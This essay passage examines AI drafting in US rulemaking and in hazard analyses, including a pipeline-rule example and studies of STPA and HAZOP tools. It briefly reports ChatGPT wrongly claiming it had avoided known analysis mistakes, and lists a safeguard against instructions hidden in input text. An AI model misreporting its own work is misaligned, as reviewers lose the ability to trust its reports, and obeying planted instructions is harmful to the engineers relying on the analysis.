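A case at the Department of Health and Human Services shows what such an error might look like. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. Language models sometimes invent sources, but false citations alone do not prove that a model wrote the policy.

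Student Defense, an advocacy group, sued the Department of Education in October 2025 for records of any AI use on public comments. Democracy Forward sued four other agencies for documents about using AI to dismantle regulations. Neither lawsuit asks a court to strike down a rule.

### Choosing rules for repeal

ProPublica describes a more ambitious plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led. A leaked DOGE presentation, first reported in July 2025, called for using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The AI would draft the documents and government lawyers would edit them.

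Skerry's *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* describes SweetREX, a DOGE tool that selects rules to eliminate, drafts the proposed and final repeals, and analyses the comments. Each agency decides how much human approval to require. It is unclear whether any agency has put SweetREX into use, but the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies rules for repeal and drafts documents, according to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

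Repealing a rule generally requires a new rule and typically takes about a year (GovExec, 2025), so a repeal should go through the same checks. The greater danger is the target of eliminating half the rules. If an agency has 1,000 rules and 200 are obsolete, meeting that target means repealing at least 300 that still serve a purpose, however accurately the AI identifies the obsolete ones. In STPA's terms, repealing a safety rule that people still need means stopping a control action too soon.

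The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* makes a better argument for such tools. It suggests using AI to search the federal code for duplication and rules that depart from the laws they are based on, so that staff know where to look. Such a search does not require a quota, and staff can check each result. But The Regulatory Review's *Robots Reviewing Agency Rules* (2021) summarises a warning from the law professor Catherine Sharkey that updating rules with AI may reduce transparency and accountability.

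### How a dropped exception could reach a pipeline

A regulation is a high-level constraint because it works only through the companies and workers who follow it. Suppose the department has a rule that requires gas companies to inspect buried steel pipes for corrosion every five years, or every year if a pipe is near homes and has lost its protective coating. The department asks a language model to shorten the rule. The new version reads well and keeps the five-year interval, but it leaves out the yearly inspections.

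The pipes in this example have walls 6 mm thick, need at least 3 mm to be safe, and lose 1 mm a year once their coating is gone. A yearly inspection would find the damage while at least 5 mm remained. Under the new rule, a pipe that loses its coating just after an inspection reaches the safety limit in three years, two years before its next inspection.

The company copies the five-year interval into its manual, its software schedules the inspections, and its technicians carry out each one correctly. A government inspector, or an automated compliance checker that uses the published text, would find nothing wrong. If the company asks another language model to write its hazard analysis from the new rule, that analysis could omit the exception too.

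| Stage | Who could notice | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | An engineer who knows why the exception exists | The engineer has left, or reads only the new version |
| White House review | Economists and lawyers | The rule looks simpler and cheaper |
| Public comment | Safety groups, unions, state inspectors, companies | Companies save money, and residents seldom read proposed rules |
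| Company manual | The company's corrosion engineers | They assume the regulator had evidence for the change |
| Inspection | A technician who finds bare pipe beside houses | The technician can report it but cannot change the schedule |
| Court | A judge | Nobody sues, or the case concerns a different part of the rule |

This fits the first prediction, in which a high-level error affects every level below it even though those levels work as specified. Some companies would probably keep the yearly inspections because an explosion costs far more than an inspection, which would limit the damage but leave the rule uncorrected.

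If the model had instead changed "five years" to "five months", companies would have complained immediately about the cost. They have less reason to complain about a rule that is too lax, just as Luna's staff had little reason to report its leniency. Public comment is therefore likely to catch overly strict rules more reliably than overly lax ones.

The dropped exception is easiest to catch within the department. Ordinary software can compare the old and new texts and list every deletion, and an engineer can then ask why each was made. A wrong threshold in a new rule is harder to find because there is no earlier version to compare it with, so someone has to recalculate the number from the evidence.

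### The case for drafting with AI

Slow rulemaking made the Walkerton outbreak larger and can leave outdated limits in force for aircraft or pipelines. An understaffed agency could use a fast drafting tool to update such limits sooner.

Ascher opposes automating most of the work but thinks language models could act as diligent junior colleagues who review research, explain competing views, improve prose and look for weaknesses in a proposal. Human drafters and models both leave things out. In the pipeline example, a second model told to look for missing exceptions might find the one that the first model dropped.

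AI could help the public as well. The National Academy of Public Administration argues that machine-readable rules would help officials find overlaps and help people find the parts of a proposal that affect them. In GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalls contractors photocopying public comments and cutting them up to sort them. He says software now sorts comments quickly and "rather effectively".

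Supporters can fairly add that employees still review the draft, the White House still examines important rules, and opponents can still comment and sue.

But drafting is not always the cause of the delay. Skerry (2026) argues in *Don't Believe the Hype* that corporate and political opposition is the largest obstacle to new rules. She wrote this for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes using AI in rulemaking, but what happened in Walkerton supports her argument. Drafting the reporting rule faster would not have helped while Ontario's officials believed the government did not want it.

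### Can people check the drafts?

At 20 minutes a draft, an employee using Gemini could produce 24 drafts in an eight-hour day. If a careful review of each draft takes 40 hours, one reviewer would need 24 weeks to check them all. Ascher sensibly concludes that the amount of text an agency generates should depend on how much its people can properly check, which is hard to reconcile with "flooding the zone".

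Skerry goes further and argues that checking a draft would probably take longer than having experts write it, because reviewers must also look for evidence the model missed. She gives no measurements, and which takes longer surely varies. Ascher gives a more useful example: a lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court case, but would find it much harder to check that the rule is consistent with every relevant case. He thinks agencies should avoid using AI where checking takes about as much effort as doing the work.

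Skerry also compares language models to predictive text on a phone. This comparison badly understates what current models can do, but review remains a problem even with better models. If errors become rarer, reviewers get less practice at finding them and more reason to trust the next draft.

Ascher warns that polished, confident prose may lead staff to defer to a model, a tendency called automation bias. He does not cite experiments on people who write rules. Liu's software experiment supports the warning indirectly, because its AI managers helped far more by planning the work than by reviewing it afterwards. Those reviewers were language models, so people might do better at reviewing. But the result is some reason for an engineer to decide what a rule should require before Gemini writes anything.

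Expertise may also decline. The department's workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by almost 4,000 during Trump's second term, and more than 100 of those lost were lawyers. Those departures, which AI did not cause, leave fewer people to review its work. The remaining staff may learn less if they only edit drafts. Ascher quotes Dooling's warning that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking". The warning is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the effect on the department's staff.

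### When software reads the objections

More rules would also give the public more to review. A safety group with two engineers can't study ten times as many proposals, so the extra volume would weaken public review even if comment periods stayed the same length.

The department's use of AI to read comments could weaken it further. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report, says the department uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies commenters as supportive, opposed or neutral.

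Sentiment is a poor guide to errors. A pipeline engineer might write, "I support this rule, but you have left out the yearly inspections." The software could correctly count this as support and still miss the omission. If ten of 20,000 comments mention the missing exception, they make up 0.05% of the total, and a chart of opinions would hide the most important comments. This is how aggregated feedback would fail according to the second prediction.

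Ascher suggests testing a model on comments from past rules and comparing its summary with the agency's own. He also suggests checking its summaries of new comments against the comments staff consider significant. A random sample would be less reliable for finding rare warnings. If staff read 500 of the 20,000 comments, they would have about a 22% chance of seeing any of the ten.

Officials could also misuse the tool deliberately. In 2025, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge in fewer than 120 characters whether humanities grants fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. At the panel GovExec covered, the civil rights lawyer Jonathan Walter warned that officials could use AI in the same way to discard comments that mentioned race or gender. He gave no example of an agency doing this.

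### What a court would examine

A court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. Jones and Ünel argue that the law does not prohibit agencies from using AI to write rules. If the agency weighs the evidence, considers alternatives and answers significant comments in the final rule, a court will probably not ask how the rule was written. They think an agency would be safer asking a model for three possible standards and choosing between them than adopting the only one the model offers.

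Ascher thinks there are reasonable but untested arguments that merely proofreading a model's output does not satisfy the agency's duty to decide. The two positions are compatible because an agency might break the law by approving a draft without thinking, but opponents would need evidence that it had done so.

The court's test has a more basic limit as a safety check, because judges examine whether the agency explained its decision reasonably. They may uphold a dangerous rule if it is well explained, and may strike down a safe one that isn't. A court would uphold the rule despite the dropped exception if nobody had raised the issue and the rest of the reasoning was sound.

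The department's record-keeping rules could make a court challenge to a regulation harder. The department destroys Gemini's prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff transfer them to an official records system, but a court case may begin months after the first draft. An essay in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that government purchasing rules are unsuited to obtaining the information about a model's training that agencies and courts need.

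Jones and Ünel recommend that agencies disclose which model they used, at what stages, what information they gave it and how staff reviewed the results. Ascher wants reviewers to see the prompts too, because a request for arguments in favour of a rule tends to produce them. The department could make both possible by saving every prompt and draft with the rule's official records. An engineer could then find out whether someone had asked Gemini to remove the yearly inspections or whether the model had dropped them by mistake.

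## Language models that write hazard analyses and operating procedures

Language models now draft some of the documents that companies use to apply federal safety rules to pipelines and chemical plants. In a hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong and set a safety constraint for each hazard. They then turn the constraints into alarms, operating procedures and inspection schedules. These documents are control actions by a high-level controller, because people and machines may follow them for years.

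Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. Suppose a chemical plant cools a reaction vessel with water. The analysis lists a loss of cooling, so the plant has a temperature alarm, a shutdown procedure and a monthly pump test. But the analysis leaves out a leak of cooling water into the vessel, where the water would react violently with the contents. The plant then has no leak detector, no procedure for a leak and no inspection of the cooling coil, so operators can follow every instruction and still get no warning of one.

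A procedure can also be unsafe in any of STPA's four ways. It might leave out a step, include a harmful one, tell the operator to open the feed before the cooling is running, or end a flushing step too soon.

### An STPA of the analysis tool

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have used AI to analyse aircraft, infusion pumps and brakes but have not analysed the AI tools themselves. The team built a tool that performs STPA and then applied STPA to it.

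An engineer gives the tool a short description of a system, and a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why that combination does not apply. Every unsafe action also gets an entry for a safety constraint. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording, unverified standards and missing links between hazards and constraints.

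This design stops the model from skipping one of the four types, but only for controllers on its list. With five controllers that each have three control actions, the software creates 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 entries. If the model leaves one of the five, such as the maintenance crew, off the list, the software creates only 48 entries, and the report can still show them all as complete.

Thoroughness also depends heavily on the model. Five models analyzed an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, and the average number of unsafe control actions they listed per system ranged from 45 to 183. No safety engineer checked how many entries were valid, so the longer lists may not be better. When some of one model's answers were cut short, the tool marked eight entries as not applicable. It logged the substitutions, but an entry marked this way gets no safety constraint. An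 engineer who read only the finished list could wrongly conclude that the model had found no danger in those eight cases.

The STPA of the tool treats five parts of the system as controllers: the language model, the automatic checks, a program that compares several models' answers, a gate that releases reports, and the engineer on call. The analysis led to eight safeguards.

| Hazard | Safeguard |
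|---|---|
| A call to the model leaves no record | Log every call |
| Nobody can reproduce an analysis | Save the inputs and settings of each run |
| The model's version changes unnoticed | Record the exact version |
| Confidential details stay in the logs | Store a short code computed from the text instead of the text |
| The model's standing instructions change between runs | Record a code that reveals any change to them |
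| Two models seem to disagree because they use different names | Match findings by content |
| A report goes out with unresolved errors | Block the PDF and email versions |
| Text hidden in the system description steers the analysis | Treat the description as data and ignore any instructions in it |

The block on unfinished reports is sensibly designed. Engineers always get a working copy, so they can repair a faulty analysis, and they can override the block by recording a reason. But the checks mostly examine wording and structure, so a constraint with a precise but wrong temperature limit could pass all of them.

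### What the safeguards achieved

Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard or leaving out a type of unsafe action. They ran each request three times under different instructions and scored the responses from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe).

| Instructions given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| Anthropic's general principles for Claude, from 2023 | 1.05 |
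| 21 rules about hazard analysis | 1.85 |

Specific rules therefore helped a great deal, while general principles hardly helped. Adding the eight safeguards to the instructions made no significant difference. Tetteh and colleagues reasonably explain that single text requests don't use safeguards such as logs or release gates, but this also means nobody has measured whether the safeguards keep a bad analysis from reaching a plant. The researchers scored the responses by their own view of what is safe, and they acknowledge that practising engineers have not scored the same responses.

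They also report that two Claude models recovered all eight safeguards by analysing the tool, but the models' instructions already contained the safeguards, often alongside the hazard the models were supposed to raise, which weakens this evidence. In a more informative run without those instructions, two older OpenAI models raised an average of 4.7 of the eight themes, according to a keyword search, so at least some of these hazards are apparent from the tool's description alone.

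### How models compare with human analysts

The first studies used models that are now badly out of date. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had a model suggest unsafe control actions and their causes for a simple water heater. Two experienced analysts judged the answers, and *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that 64% contained useful information. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with human experts on emergency braking and electricity demand. They found ChatGPT unreliable on its own but thought it might outperform experts if people designed the process carefully.

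John Thomas, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, was less impressed. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024), he describes asking ChatGPT for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. It listed component faults, such as a broken thermal control system, but STPA calls for dangerous states of the whole satellite. After two hours and 22 prompts, it had produced two acceptable hazards. Human analysts had found three, and the one ChatGPT missed appears to be that the satellite could expose people or sensitive equipment to harmful emissions. After 20 to 30 minutes of learning, a person new to STPA typically needs 10 to 20 minutes for the same task.

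Thomas used simple prompts and an old model, so his timings are weak evidence about current systems. His analysis of the human reviewer is more relevant to them. ChatGPT could correctly list the common mistakes in the handbook but wrongly claim to have avoided them. A reviewer might take the accurate list as proof of understanding and approve ChatGPT's analysis.

Results since then have been mixed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models completed the tasks with "a high degree of accuracy" in tests on real STPA analyses by engineers and researchers. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, without help, failed to apply systems thinking or build on their own earlier answers.

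In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested four models on a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a plant diagram asking what would happen if, for example, a flow were too high or reversed. The models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one written by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid, so similar wording evidently doesn't ensure that the events described make sense for the plant.

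The models also proposed mostly procedural safeguards. An instruction to check a valve is easy to write, but it works only if somebody follows it, whereas a relief valve opens automatically. A plant that adopted such an analysis would depend heavily on its operators.

These four models included GPT-4o, which is now old. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, against certified car safety engineers. Its 3,000 cases cover different traffic situations but all concern one fault, a car that produces drive force when it should not. Engineers rate how often each situation occurs, how badly people could be hurt and how easily someone could avoid the harm. A standard table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, or into no special level.

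The models were very good at identifying who was at risk but poor at rating the danger. The best model chose the same safety level as the engineers in 53% of cases. On a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, the best score was 0.26 out of 1. A few handwritten rules, such as giving any case with a pedestrian the highest severity, beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on that measure.

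Some of these mistakes would leave a hazard without proper protection, because it would stay in the document without the stricter engineering that engineers had required. The models assigned no special level to 15% of the hazards that engineers had placed at level A, B or C, and to 41% when asked to write out their reasoning first.

The engineers' answers are also imperfect. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the entries before discussing them, but they were checking existing analyses, which probably raised their agreement. Missing information may also explain some of the models' errors. In one published example, the engineers described a downhill road and a car 33 metres ahead, and the model left out both. The scenario printed with the example gives the distance but not the slope.

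### AI-written nuclear licence documents

The US nuclear industry has begun to use AI for documents of this kind. Companies must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence, and much of the application explains why the plant is safe. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports a demonstration for the Department of Energy in which a tool from the company Everstar wrote one 208-page chapter in about a day. The department estimates that a team would usually take four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the chapter called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", or first version.

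This result is promising for drafting, but it rests on one expert's impression rather than a count of errors. The tool also worked from existing preliminary safety documents, so it did not have to discover the plant's hazards. Any hazard missing from those documents would probably be missing from the chapter too. At ten minutes a page, a reviewer would need about 35 hours to check all 208 pages, so the company can safely count on the month saved on writing only if it sets aside that week for review.

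The NRC states that its own AI plan "emphasizes safeguards, oversight and human judgment in all agency activities". That commitment covers the agency's staff and does not specify what an applicant's engineers must check in an AI-written chapter. Long-standing NRC rules are more specific, requiring an applicant's information to be complete and accurate in all material respects and "individuals or groups" other than the original designers to verify a design. Both requirements apply regardless of who or what wrote the document, so an applicant could not blame its software for omitting a hazard.

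The NRC is also using AI in licensing reviews. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that Basia Sall, the agency's deputy chief AI officer, said the technology was shortening reviews. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) reports that Microsoft is working with the Department of Energy to reduce licensing paperwork at national laboratories. If applicants and the NRC come to rely on similar models, the NRC's model could fail to detect an omission by the applicant's model.

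### Second analyst or first draft?

Supporters argue that a model can widen an analyst's search. STPA is long and repetitive, and a tired engineer may rush the later entries. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) found models effective at exploring problems systematically with an STPA checklist. *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, in The Chemical Engineer, describes a trial of a tool called HAZOP.AI. The tool's results improved dramatically within a week as engineers refined the instructions, although some failures it suggested were never credible.

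False suggestions matter less when people have already done their own analysis. In the HAZOP study, Gemini produced about 34 scenarios per worksheet. If only a quarter were valid, an engineer would have to discard about 25, which might take an hour. Finding one real hazard that the team had missed would easily justify that time.

Critics reply that a model can write a convincing analysis without understanding the plant. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* uses a household smoke alarm to show what such an analysis might miss. Repeated false alarms annoy the residents, who disconnect the alarm and then get no warning of a later fire. An analyst who treats each false alarm as a sensor fault misses this sequence. The essay warns of an "illusion of completeness" and recommends checking every suggestion against an explicit model of the system. Engineers would check whether the parts exist,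 the dangerous state is reachable and the proposed action breaks a safety constraint. These checks would remove many invalid scenarios but cannot find a hazard that nobody has suggested.

There are good arguments for and against using language models to draft these documents, and which apply depends largely on whether the AI or the human analysts work first. Siddique argues that an AI draft narrows what its reviewers look for. They spend their time checking the hazards on the page, adopt the draft's categories and doubt their own ideas if the AI didn't mention them. Managers may also shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes. Siddique calls the combined effect a "competence shadow" and illustrates it with a person who finds 85% of hazards alone and an AI that finds 65%.

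| How they work | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 85% |
| The AI drafts and one person reviews | 68% |
| The AI drafts and three people review | 73% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| One person works first, then the AI suggests additions | 90% |

The 73% comes from applying Siddique's formula to three reviewers, for a fairer comparison with three independent analysts. All the figures are based on assumptions, not measurements. Siddique assumes that a hurried reviewer finds only about 9% of the hazards missing from the AI's draft. A reviewer who found 57% of them would do as well as a person working alone, since 65% + 0.57 × 35% is about 85%.

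Nobody knows which figure better fits safety engineers. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. That supports the general worry, but the consultants were not looking for hazards. A direct test would give some engineers an AI draft and have others write their own list first, then compare how many known hazards each group found.

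Until someone runs that test, engineers should write their own list before they see the AI's. This protects their independent judgement and gives them the benefit of the model's wider search. Writing their own list first saves less time than reviewing the model's draft, but the model can still do the formatting, cross-references and repetitive entries.

### When the same model reviews its own analysis

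A missing hazard is harder for a reviewer to catch than a false statement, which can be checked against the plant. The reviewer has to think of the hazard independently, and a model that missed it while writing the analysis may well miss it again while reviewing. In Project Vend, Seymour similarly shared Claudius's blind spots.

Suppose a plant has 50 hazards and a model lists 40. A second copy of the model might confirm nearly all 40 but add only one or two of the missing ten. Its report would look reassuring because it confirmed so much of the list.

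Comparing two models' answers has a similar weakness, because a hazard that both leave out produces no disagreement. In the main tests by Tetteh and colleagues, each pair of models came from a single developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic, which may have made shared omissions more likely. The comparison program also reported differences in wording as disagreements. Its word-matching method paired only 20% of the hazards, while a method that compared meanings paired 71%. An engineer reviewing so many false disagreements could easily overlook a real one.

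As with compliance checkers, a company can test an AI reviewer on known errors. It can delete ten hazards and their constraints from an approved analysis and count how many the reviewer restores. The deleted hazards should include some that the writing model has missed in the past, because a second copy of that model is most likely to miss those.
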